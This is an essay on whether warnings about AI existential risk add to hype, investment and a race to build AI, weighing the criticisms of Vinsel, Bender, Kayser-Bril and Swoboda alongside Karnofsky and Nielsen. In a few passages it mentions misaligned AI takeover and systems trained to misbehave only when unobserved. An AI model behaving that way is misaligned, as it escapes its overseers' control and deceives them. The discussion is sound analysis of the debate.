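# Does Warning the Public About AI Risk Add to AI Hype?

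## What hype, risk communication and marginal harm mean

Over roughly the past decade, philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, staff at AI companies have warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Critics, some of whom share the fear, reply that such warnings feed the excitement that drives AI development. The dispute arises because people do not worry about a technology they think is weak. To get an audience to take AI risk seriously, a speaker must first persuade them that AI could become very powerful, and some listeners will remember only that claim.

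Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described such a case in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 post on his blog, Cold Takes. A speaker who wants a friend to care about AI risk argues that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in haste could be dangerous. The speaker starts with the first point because the friend will not care about the second without accepting it. But the first point is also easier to understand, so the friend grasps that AI matters, misses why haste is dangerous, and tries to make sure that the right people or countries build it first. In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame, which treats powerful AI mainly as a question of who builds it first, over the caution frame, which treats it as something that could harm everyone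 if people build it in haste. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen several times in cases that mattered, but he gave no examples, so his account explains how this could happen but not how often it does.

### Public warnings since 2014

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to general readers with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines far more intelligent than people might arise and why their makers might fail to control them.

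In March 2023, nine years later and four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces follows the same order as Karnofsky's conversation. It first claims that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", then asks whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the pause letter,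 but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did. The extinction statement asked for no restrictions, and the leaders of all the major AI companies signed it.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. A month later, the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, as well as religious leaders and politicians from both the left and the right.

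On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Fortune (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted much of the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It too rests on a claim about power: once AI systems automate AI development, their abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. The signers added that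 competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

### Two senses of hype

Hype means public claims or expectations about a technology that go beyond the evidence and draw attention, money or effort to it. People who argue about AI warnings often have only one part of this definition in mind, either that the claims are false (or at least unsupported) or that they have these effects.

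The first sense of hype is false inflation of what AI can do. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts as AI hype any claim about performance or ability that lacks support from sound experiment or rigorous theory. This strict standard requires a reproducible experiment, a result that holds outside the laboratory, and exact wording. A researcher whose model scores well on a multiple-choice test may report the score but not claim that the model understands language. Self-driving cars are a leading example: Musk described the problem as almost solved in 2015 and repeatedly had to qualify such claims afterwards. Thais also considers the expectation of human-level AI in the near future ungrounded. By this definition, most warnings since 2014 contain hype, because they concern systems that nobody has built and so nobody can test. Someone who thinks that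 reasonable forecasts can rest on trends and argument will find this standard of support too narrow.

In the second sense, hype is excitement that speeds development, whether or not the claims behind it are true. A sober and accurate report of a breakthrough can have this effect, and an inflated claim can fail to have it. Thais mentions several inflated claims that few people accepted or that were quickly refuted, including enthusiasts' claim that Galactica, a short-lived language model from Meta, could reason scientifically.

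People often talk past one another because they use "hype" in these two senses. Suppose a critic calls a warning hype and the speaker answers that the warning is true. That answers a critic who meant false inflation, but not one who meant that the warning will make investors and engineers hurry. Likewise, showing that a warning exaggerates doesn't show that it sped anything up. The historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into dangers, refers mainly to false inflation.

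Scholars in science and technology studies were working on the second half of the definition before the AI dispute began. They call talk about the future "performative", meaning that it changes what people do now as well as describing what may come. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that researchers study how people use the future in the present to gather resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, rather than try to predict it. One of their examples is Al Gore's phrase "information superhighway", which made the spread of the internet seem necessary and so gave it momentum. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, observes that presenting the future as a threat creates a sense of urgency, just as presenting it as an opportunity does. But Brown and Michael also note that an expectation does not guarantee the event, since the past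 is "littered with failed futures".

"Hype studies" is a recent offshoot that began with a double panel at a 2024 conference, its founders told Hendrix (2026) in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*. They regard hype as a form of power, since few people have the standing and the platforms to create it. One of the founders, Bareis (2026), defines hype in *Ask Me Anything* as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate, with much emotion, an exaggerated and implausible promise of value. He calls the people who start and exploit it "hypers". In his account, they are indifferent to whether what they say is true, though they need not be liars. They also need an audience, including journalists and social media users, to spread the promise. A warning of extinction does not fit this definition well, because it promises nothing that anyone would want. Yet Bareis holds that hype often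 appeals to hope and fear together, and his sample of prominent commentators on chatbots includes Bengio, Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia. This research, which relies on interviews and close reading of texts, gives good reason to think that talk of the future has effects, but little indication of how large they are.

### Risk communication, existential risk and salience

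People who warn the public about AI risk call this risk communication, which means telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and act on it. A notice about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, is an ordinary example. The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication's *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report for the US National Research Council, describes a two-way exchange between experts and everybody else. The exchange succeeds when it improves people's understanding and leaves them satisfied that they know as much as current knowledge allows, whether or not they agree with the speaker. Similarly, a US Environmental Protection Agency definition quoted in ITRC's *CEC Risk Perception and Communication Fact Sheet* says the aim is to give people what they need to make informed and independent judgments.

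The committee's discussion of radon shows how a message can be accurate and still mislead. A news report had compared the risk from the gas with the 2 per cent risk of dying in a car accident. The comparison may have given readers a sense of scale, but it omitted harms short of death, and the report gave radon levels in picocuries per litre, a unit unfamiliar to most people. Similarly, everything the speaker told the friend in Karnofsky's story may have been correct, but the friend still left with a poor grasp of the danger.

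Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The term would cover an AI system that escaped control and permanently disempowered everyone, but not a faulty medical chatbot that injured thousands of patients.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which can differ from how much concern they express when asked about it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her but not think about it when she chooses a candidate.

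### Total harm and marginal harm

A warning did harm only if things turned out worse than they would have if the speaker had kept quiet. If Karnofsky's friend would have read about ChatGPT the following week and rushed into AI anyway, the conversation made no difference.

The comparison can concern all warnings together or only the next one. If *H*(*n*) is the total harm done by *n* warnings, the marginal harm of one more, given everything already being said, is *H*(*n* + 1) − *H*(*n*). As an invented example, a thousand warnings might have made powerful AI arrive a year earlier, while another newspaper column would make it arrive only a minute earlier. A columnist deciding whether to write would need to consider the minute, not the year. The average is almost nine hours per warning, which is misleading if the earliest warnings caused most of the harm. Marginal harm can also exceed the average.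 A briefing for a minister who has never thought about AI might do more harm than a hundred columns for readers who think about it daily.

Repeating a familiar idea may still cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, describes an "attention hazard", the danger that arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. Someone looking for a way to do damage has countless options to search through, and public discussion narrows the search. Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* three years later, allowed that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he preferred to believe otherwise. The paper lists possible hazards without estimating how common or serious they are.

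### Four routes to harm

A warning about AI could do damage in four ways, which need not occur together and which call for different evidence.

Warnings about AI risk could raise people's estimate of AI's abilities. If that estimate is too high, people may trust systems that do not work as claimed. Thais cites software for triaging patients, allocating welfare benefits and choosing whom to lay off. But most warnings concern future systems, so this harm depends on whether listeners also come to think more highly of products already on sale.

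A warning could also draw in money and talent, even if it is accurate. Investors and engineers who hear that a technology will transform the world may want a part in it, even if they also hear that it is dangerous. Critics most often cite the founding of OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky acknowledged that one could argue that efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good by increasing investment, but said he disagreed.

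Governments are a separate audience, and they especially worried Karnofsky. He saw officials, above all in national security, as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten all countries. Such an official may hear that AI is dangerous and conclude that his own side must have it first. In a military example of Bostrom's attention hazard, a country that focuses its public discussion on defence against viruses may teach an adversary that viral weapons are worth developing. Countries could race to build AI without intending any harm, simply because each fears that the other will get there first.

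The last route is that talk about AI can crowd out other concerns. Bareis told Hendrix that attention is scarce and that talk about AI uses it up, whether admiring or critical. He conceded that critics of hype add to the problem, since they also keep people talking about AI, and that he and his colleagues were still looking for a way to avoid this. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist in the same conversation, asked whether reporters should be covering migration or the climate crisis instead. A narrower version, the distraction argument, is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. How much is lost depends on whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, or whether people who start to worry about AI's future also begin to notice its present harms.

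## The view that warnings about AI are themselves hype

Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a February 2021 Medium essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. He observed that entrepreneurs and their publicists constantly announce that self-driving cars, AI or cryptocurrencies will soon transform society. He thought that critics who believed these announcements and warned of the results depended on the publicity they claimed to oppose, and added to it.

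One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former employees of social media companies describe how the companies' products manipulate people. In the film's acted scenes, one actor plays three versions of an algorithm that work from a control room to keep a teenage boy on his phone. Vinsel thought such criticism accepted the companies' powers of persuasion largely without proof. Advertisers pay these companies in the hope of changing what people do, so a film that presents this ability as an established and terrifying fact supports the companies' sales pitch. The film may even be more persuasive than an advertisement, because the people making the claim appear to be the companies' enemies.

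Vinsel also complained about wasted effort. He used the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have, as opposed to the troubles people already face. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he returned to the point in 2024, criticising academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology but then study the latest "emerging" product, which few people use and which has not yet hurt anyone.

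The argument works best where outsiders can check the seller's claim. For example, researchers can measure whether an advertisement changed what people bought. To show that a warning about a system nobody has built is hype, a critic has to show that the forecast is unreasonable. Showing that today's products fall short of it isn't enough.

### How critics applied the charge to AI

After the pause letter of March 2023, writers began to apply Vinsel's word "criti-hype" to warnings about AI. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* complained that mainstream Western media had repeated the letter's dramatic claims uncritically and so inflated them further. It located the danger of AI in surveillance, data theft and resource extraction. The introduction to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, said more bluntly that people who tell you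 a technology could ruin everyone are selling something.

That accusation is harsher than the essay's. If *The Social Dilemma* helped social media companies, it did so by accident, whereas several signers of the extinction statement run companies that would gain from the publicity. So some critics accuse people who warn about AI of being gullible, while others accuse them of marketing. The marketing charge does not fit academics with nothing to sell, though they may still be gullible.

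Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, offered an explanation that does not assume a deliberate scheme. In a 2023 remark that OODA Loop relayed from the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, she likened talk of extinction to ghost stories, which spread because people find it exciting to be afraid. This could explain why the idea spread so fast, but a frightening idea can still be true.

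Critics make at least five claims, which often appear together but need different evidence. They say that warnings overstate what AI can do, lead people to rely on it too much, attract investment, give executives control of the policy debate, and distract from present harms.

### Overstated ability and over-reliance

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has pressed the claim about ability hardest. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* and wrote *The AI Con*. In *"AI safety" is AI hype*, published in the podcast's newsletter, Bender (2024) described parodying an open letter called "Build AI for a Better Future", whose first signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and attributing the letter to "the 'AI Safety' crowd". Many people told her that she had confused two opposing camps. She replied that their rhetoric was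 nearly indistinguishable and that some people had signed both this letter and the pause letter. In her view, "doomers" and "boosters" are talking to each other about the technology and leaving out the people who build, sell and use it and the people it harms.

Bender's main example was a *TIME* article on a report that the US government had commissioned from Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The report warned of an "extinction-level threat" and recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bender objected that such a limit rests on the assumption that ever larger models lead to general intelligence, and that it is always set just above what companies have already built. The report also suggested possible jail terms for publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Bender thought this focused on the wrong danger, and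 she listed other harms: the theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up the systems' output, pollution of the information people rely on, environmental damage, and institutions that use algorithms to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

Bender was right that the two camps share a premise, but they ask for very different things. According to *TIME*, the report's proposals would "radically disrupt the AI industry". They included a legal limit on computing power, possibly just above the amount used for GPT-4. Companies that planned to sell larger models had good reason to oppose it. Bender also doubted that a language model would help someone seeking information about weapons much more than a web search or a library would. Researchers can test this claim, but she made it about the models of early 2024, and the answer may change with each new generation.

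A 2024 discourse analysis gives a philosophical basis for the charge that warnings about AI are hype. It uses three tests from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers contribute to mutual understanding only if they say what is true, mean it, and respect the norms that apply. Someone who fails any of these tests is acting strategically, trying to influence others by something other than the better argument. The analysis concludes that what it calls the existential threat argument fails all three. According to that argument, AI that surpasses human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it.

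On whether the warning is true, the analysis draws on philosophers who deny that describing a brain's parts and how they interact can explain intelligence. They hold that it is the whole person who thinks and understands, not the neurons, so copying the brain's workings in a machine would not be enough to make it intelligent. Many philosophers and neuroscientists reject this view, but the warning could be true even if the view were correct. A system that made plans and carried them out well enough to defeat its operators would be dangerous whether or not it understood anything.

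The case against the speakers' sincerity is more concrete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of existential risk while his company tried to build the technology he was warning about, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman called for regulation. Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. In September 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that the extinction statement expressed an "expert consensus", though many experts disagreed with it. His government's strategy was to make Britain an "AI superpower". These examples give good reason to distrust particular speakers, though an insincere speaker can still be right. The analysis uses them to illustrate a tendency and does not survey everyone who gives such warnings, and it concedes that some of those people probably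 mean what they say.

It also objects on normative grounds that warnings rest on longtermism, the view that people should give the most weight to how their actions affect the far future, and on Western values that companies impose on the rest of the world. That may be a fair criticism of some organisations, but someone who expects AI to kill her own children can object to it without any theory about the far future.

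In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic writing on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases of scholarly articles in September 2024 and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and articles that only touched on the subject, and at least two reviewers read each of the remaining 81. Many of the articles described machines in human terms or tied the loss of control to consciousness, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine. Others calculated the probability of catastrophe, which made their guesses look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, data, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the futures these articles described were closer to Brock's "wishful worries" than to prospects that policymakers should prioritize.

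This is the best evidence that much of the published case for existential risk is weak, but it doesn't establish that the risk is small. Bareis and colleagues write that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They also note that blogs, books and other work that isn't peer-reviewed dominate the debate, so their sample leaves out much of what persuaded the public and perhaps some of the better arguments.

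Critics also blame the same exaggeration for over-reliance on AI. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has attributed many AI risks to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype", and according to the Habermasian analysis, officials with a false picture of AI might automate the wrong decisions. A manager who reads that AI may soon outwit humanity could easily suppose that it can already choose between job applicants, but she could also decide not to use it at all. None of these critics measured which reaction is more common.

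### Investment and influence over policy

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As summarised in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about what to regulate.

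Both complaints could apply even if the warning is true, since an official who believes that AI could end civilisation may well ask the people who make it for advice. Bareis and colleagues add that companies promote the idea of general intelligence to increase their own value, and that they are sure to get attention when they say their own products might escape control. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, extends the charge to research institutes, which he considers too close to the industry and believes help it spread speculation. Both works make claims about cause and effect, but neither measures how much money or influence followed from such talk.

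Critics have also compared what executives say with what they do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement, argued that if the industry's leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. They carried on, which is a good reason to doubt that they thought extinction was imminent. It is weaker evidence that they were insincere about a later danger, because an executive may believe that stopping alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. That excuse is convenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an executive believes it.

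The fullest account of existential risk as a lobbying strategy is Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. It begins with cigarette company executives meeting in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they called for more research, and other industries later copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the chance or the scale of a disaster. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have done something new by exaggerating a future danger so that current harms look small and only the makers of the technology appear able to control it.

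Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. When US officials in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed the risks of AI, they did not include the collapse of society. The pause letter appeared in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He says that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later. As a precedent, he says that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a planned high-speed railway in California.

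The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits a simpler story in which ChatGPT alarmed politicians and ordinary lobbying weakened the law. Choosing between them would require evidence from inside the Commission about whether the warning changed von der Leyen's position. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and used it. He also cites the pause letter as an industry move, though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. They did sign the extinction statement, which supports his argument better because it did not require them to do anything.

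### The distraction argument

Perhaps the most common complaint is that warnings draw attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, has called the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a release about a paper by academic ethicists, likewise accuses industry leaders and celebrities of monopolising the debate. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on press coverage of technology, told Tech Policy Press in *As the AI Bubble Deflates* that inflated terms such as "God-like AI" distort public knowledge and lead to misguided political decisions.

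Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers at European universities, noticed that people mostly made this argument in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, where nobody had to state its steps. They reconstructed it as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation; AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
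2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubted both. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has an interest in the answer. That is a reason to check the paper's evidence carefully. The same applies to evidence from AlgorithmWatch, whose work concerns present harms.

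They asked three questions about the claim about hype and investment. The first was whether investment had risen while people were talking about existential risk. It had, with funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. The second was whether the talk had caused the increase, and they said there was no evidence that it had. They preferred a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and money, which sped up development, and this made more people worry about existential risk. The third was whether investment would distract from present harms if warnings did cause it. They saw no reason to assume so, since some of the money could pay for work on those harms.

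They also denied that warnings must portray AI as an all-powerful machine that countries need to build no matter what. Some warnings concern far more limited systems. In one case they cited, researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. A warning based on that result still presents AI as powerful, but in a specific way that other scientists can check.

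Swoboda and colleagues rely on individual examples to argue against the other three effects. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates but attribute this to the power and resources they already had, pointing out that tobacco and energy executives were also prominent and usually played risks down. Kayser-Bril uses the same history to argue that the AI industry's behaviour is new. Both can be right, since executives may have long had this influence without using it to emphasise risks. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that companies still care about present harms, noting that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But a company can fix an embarrassing product and still prefer to discuss distant dangers with legislators.

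As evidence about politicians, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This shows that legislators did not abandon present harms. But the state legislature had passed the bill that Newsom vetoed, so his veto is poor evidence that existential risk took up little of legislators' time. Bareis and colleagues cite the same bill as evidence that existential risk was shaping policy.

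On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it still received funding. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that taking extinction seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. Search trends are not conclusive evidence, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided this problem by using experiments to compare people who read different messages. They found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about present harms.

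However, legislative time and research money are also limited. Swoboda and colleagues concede that this creates some trade-offs. Cleaning biased or abusive material out of training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so someone worried mainly about catastrophe would spend the money elsewhere. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which seems right for public concern and the broad direction of policy. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for how researchers and regulators divide their time.

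### What remains of the charge

Swoboda and colleagues were testing whether warnings distract, and their reconstruction of the argument treats everything else as a step towards the conclusion that they do. Yet the editorial in *Nature* objected to investment and a race between countries because these could be harmful in themselves. If warnings speed up the development of dangerous systems, that harm remains even if people still worry about biased hiring software. The reconstruction also lists the four effects together in its first premise. Disproving one effect makes that premise false, but a critic could drop that effect and keep the others.

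Their finding on investment is also weaker than it may sound. Absence of evidence counts against an effect only if someone has looked where the effect would show, and Swoboda and colleagues cite no study that did. As an invented example, if warnings accounted for 2 per cent of the $25.2 billion, they would have unintentionally brought the companies about $500 million. That is a large sum, but nobody could detect it by looking at the yearly total. ChatGPT may well explain most of the increase but not all of it, and it cannot explain anything that happened before its release in November 2022. Warnings reached far fewer people before then, but some of those people went on to found AI companies.

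The critics claim that warnings attracted money, but so far they have supported this with a plausible mechanism and a suspicious coincidence of interests, which don't show that it happened. Their case is stronger when they can point to a specific exaggeration, such as a politician calling a disputed forecast a consensus.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, raised a different objection to the editorial. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, and Matthew Connelly accused the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the risk is real and an influential publication persuades people to ignore it, the result could be far worse than some misplaced concern. This is a good argument against dismissing the risk because it is uncertain. But people who issue warnings must also consider the consequences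 of error, because a warning that hastened the catastrophe would do great harm.

Even an accurate warning could have that effect. The complaint in *Nature* about investment would still apply to it, although such a warning would not be criti-hype in Vinsel's sense, since it does not exaggerate.

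## The view that warnings speed up the race to build AI

Some of the people who worry most about warnings themselves expect AI to become very powerful and perhaps to kill everyone. They fear that people who hear this will build it sooner. Bender complains that warnings give the public a false picture of the technology, whereas Karnofsky worries that listeners may accept a true picture of AI's power and respond to it badly.

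A speaker who has exaggerated AI's power can stop exaggerating. The complaint that warnings speed up the race is harder to address, because someone who believes that AI will be powerful can't honestly explain the danger without saying so. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly weakens the charge of exaggeration, but it also gives listeners more reason to hurry to build it.

### From hearing a warning to joining the race

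Karnofsky's friend accepts that AI could be enormously powerful but doesn't see why haste is dangerous, and so rushes to help the right side build it first. To justify racing because AI could be powerful, the friend must also assume that somebody will build powerful AI soon anyway, that being first brings a lasting advantage, and that whoever builds the system will control it.

The second half of the speaker's argument would have challenged the assumption about control. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could harm its makers as easily as their rivals. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky wrote that this idea has very different implications from the general claim that AI is dangerous, because it gives the builders a reason to slow down and cooperate. The general claim may instead encourage them to race, since "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful".

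Karnofsky also worried about listeners who take the danger seriously but understand it poorly. If AI systems cause some alarming incidents, and the incidents become rare after companies train the systems to behave better, such a listener may conclude that the problem was less serious than it seemed and that development can go ahead at full speed. But the training might have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody would notice. In that case the warning would have failed, though it may not have done any harm, because someone who had never heard of the risk would not have been cautious in the first place.

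Karnofsky worried most about national-security officials as an audience. In a footnote, he recommended two articles, *Killer Apps* and *Technology Roulette*, which try to persuade policymakers that "superiority is not synonymous with security". An official convinced of AI's power could still need to hear that winning the race might not make his country safe. Karnofsky was giving his impression of how governments think, and he cited no study of how officials respond to warnings.

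### The competition and caution frames

Karnofsky first set out the two frames in a September 2021 Cold Takes post, *How to make the best of the most important century?* The caution frame concerns how the world gets to very advanced AI. The worst outcome he described is a takeover by misaligned AI. He considered it almost as bad for countries or other groups to control their AI systems but use them to outgrow or fight one another. Negotiated limits would be better, and the best outcome would be enough cooperation to put off irreversible decisions while people work out what future they want. Someone who thinks this way will try to build trust between the major powers and discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research.

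In the competition frame, the most important question is which governments and companies will make the decisions when powerful AI arrives. Someone who thinks this way may want more investment in AI in less authoritarian countries, or may help a company with wise leaders move faster. So two people who take AI seriously can want opposite things, and each may think the other is making a disaster more likely.

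Karnofsky expected competition to attract more people than it should. Helping the good side beat the bad side stirs people more than avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and they are often too confident about which side is good. Speeding up AI can also be lucrative and exciting. Falling behind a hostile country is easy to fear, while misaligned AI is an abstract danger that reminds people of *The Terminator*.

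These reasons are plausible, but most of them would apply even if nobody gave a warning. The prospect of profit, for example, would have brought many people into AI anyway. The reasons explain what listeners are likely to do once they are paying attention to AI, but don't show that the warning drew their attention.

The friend may be right to join the race. Karnofsky took both frames seriously and did not know which was more useful. He noted that someone who cares mainly about caution might still want one country to hurry, so that it gains a large enough lead to take its time later. Much depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI do what its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. The friend could be doing good if this is easy, because who builds AI first may then be the most important question, but if it is very hard, haste could be fatal whoever wins.

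Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would make the future drastically worse below 5 per cent, and others above 95 per cent. So even people who share Karnofsky's general outlook could disagree about whether his story ends badly.

### Whether raising awareness did more harm than good

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Karnofsky allowed that efforts to raise awareness may have sped up AI, but he did not think they had done net harm. He imagined a world without them, in which almost nobody would know about the major risks of advanced AI and there would be hardly any community working on them. That world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he judged it worse on balance.

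A calculation with invented numbers shows why someone might accept this trade. Ten safety researchers with twenty years before dangerous AI arrives can do 200 years of work. If warnings shorten the time to fifteen years but raise the number of researchers to 300, they can do 4,500. The trade looks very good if the research makes AI safer and the five lost years weren't needed for work that extra researchers can't speed up, such as building trust between governments.

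Karnofsky had a personal interest in the answer. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that his wife was a co-founder and president of Anthropic, which gave him a large financial stake in the company, and he later joined it himself. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk that Anthropic began as a splinter group of people who thought OpenAI was not safe enough. So Karnofsky was partly judging whether the safety concern behind his wife's company had been good for the world.

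Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist and science and technology writer, had already questioned what the world gained in return for the lost time. Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* preserves his tweets from January 2021. He wrote that many of the most talented people he knew who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, seemed to have become interested partly because of arguments about safety. He thought this had probably sped up progress towards AGI meaningfully, but as far as he could tell it had "done little to make such systems safer". If he was right on both counts, the extra years of research in the example achieved very little.

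Nielsen described real people, which is better evidence than a hypothetical example. But they were his own acquaintances, and he said only that safety arguments were part of what interested them. Some would surely have gone into AI without hearing those arguments.

Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy repeated Nielsen's argument in an interview that July with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. In his version, the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI was one of the largest effects of concern about AI among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Berger was troubled that effective altruists had paid so little attention to this possibility, though he didn't claim that Nielsen was right or that faster progress was clearly bad.

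In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) later argued that even successful recruitment to safety work could speed up AI. Nielsen compared ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily prompt to say terrible things. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer helped develop the methods that made ChatGPT behave better, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers. Nielsen thought that if ChatGPT had behaved as badly as Tay, AI would have remained a minor news story. Safety work made the product attractive to customers, investors and governments. On this account, a warning that persuades a talented engineer to work on safety, as the speaker hoped, may still bring powerful AI closer.

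*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) adds that such work does not address what Nielsen considers the main danger, that superintelligence would make destructive technologies much easier to create. Other people can remove a system's safeguards or build their own version without them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. This is also an argument against Karnofsky's competition frame, because a careful company that builds superintelligence first may show less careful people how to build it too.

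Nielsen was torn about whether people should stop this work, since researchers learn much faster from real systems than from abstract speculation. His argument also applies mainly to work that makes products more useful, and a warning that persuades a legislator to restrict AI development doesn't make a chatbot easier to sell.

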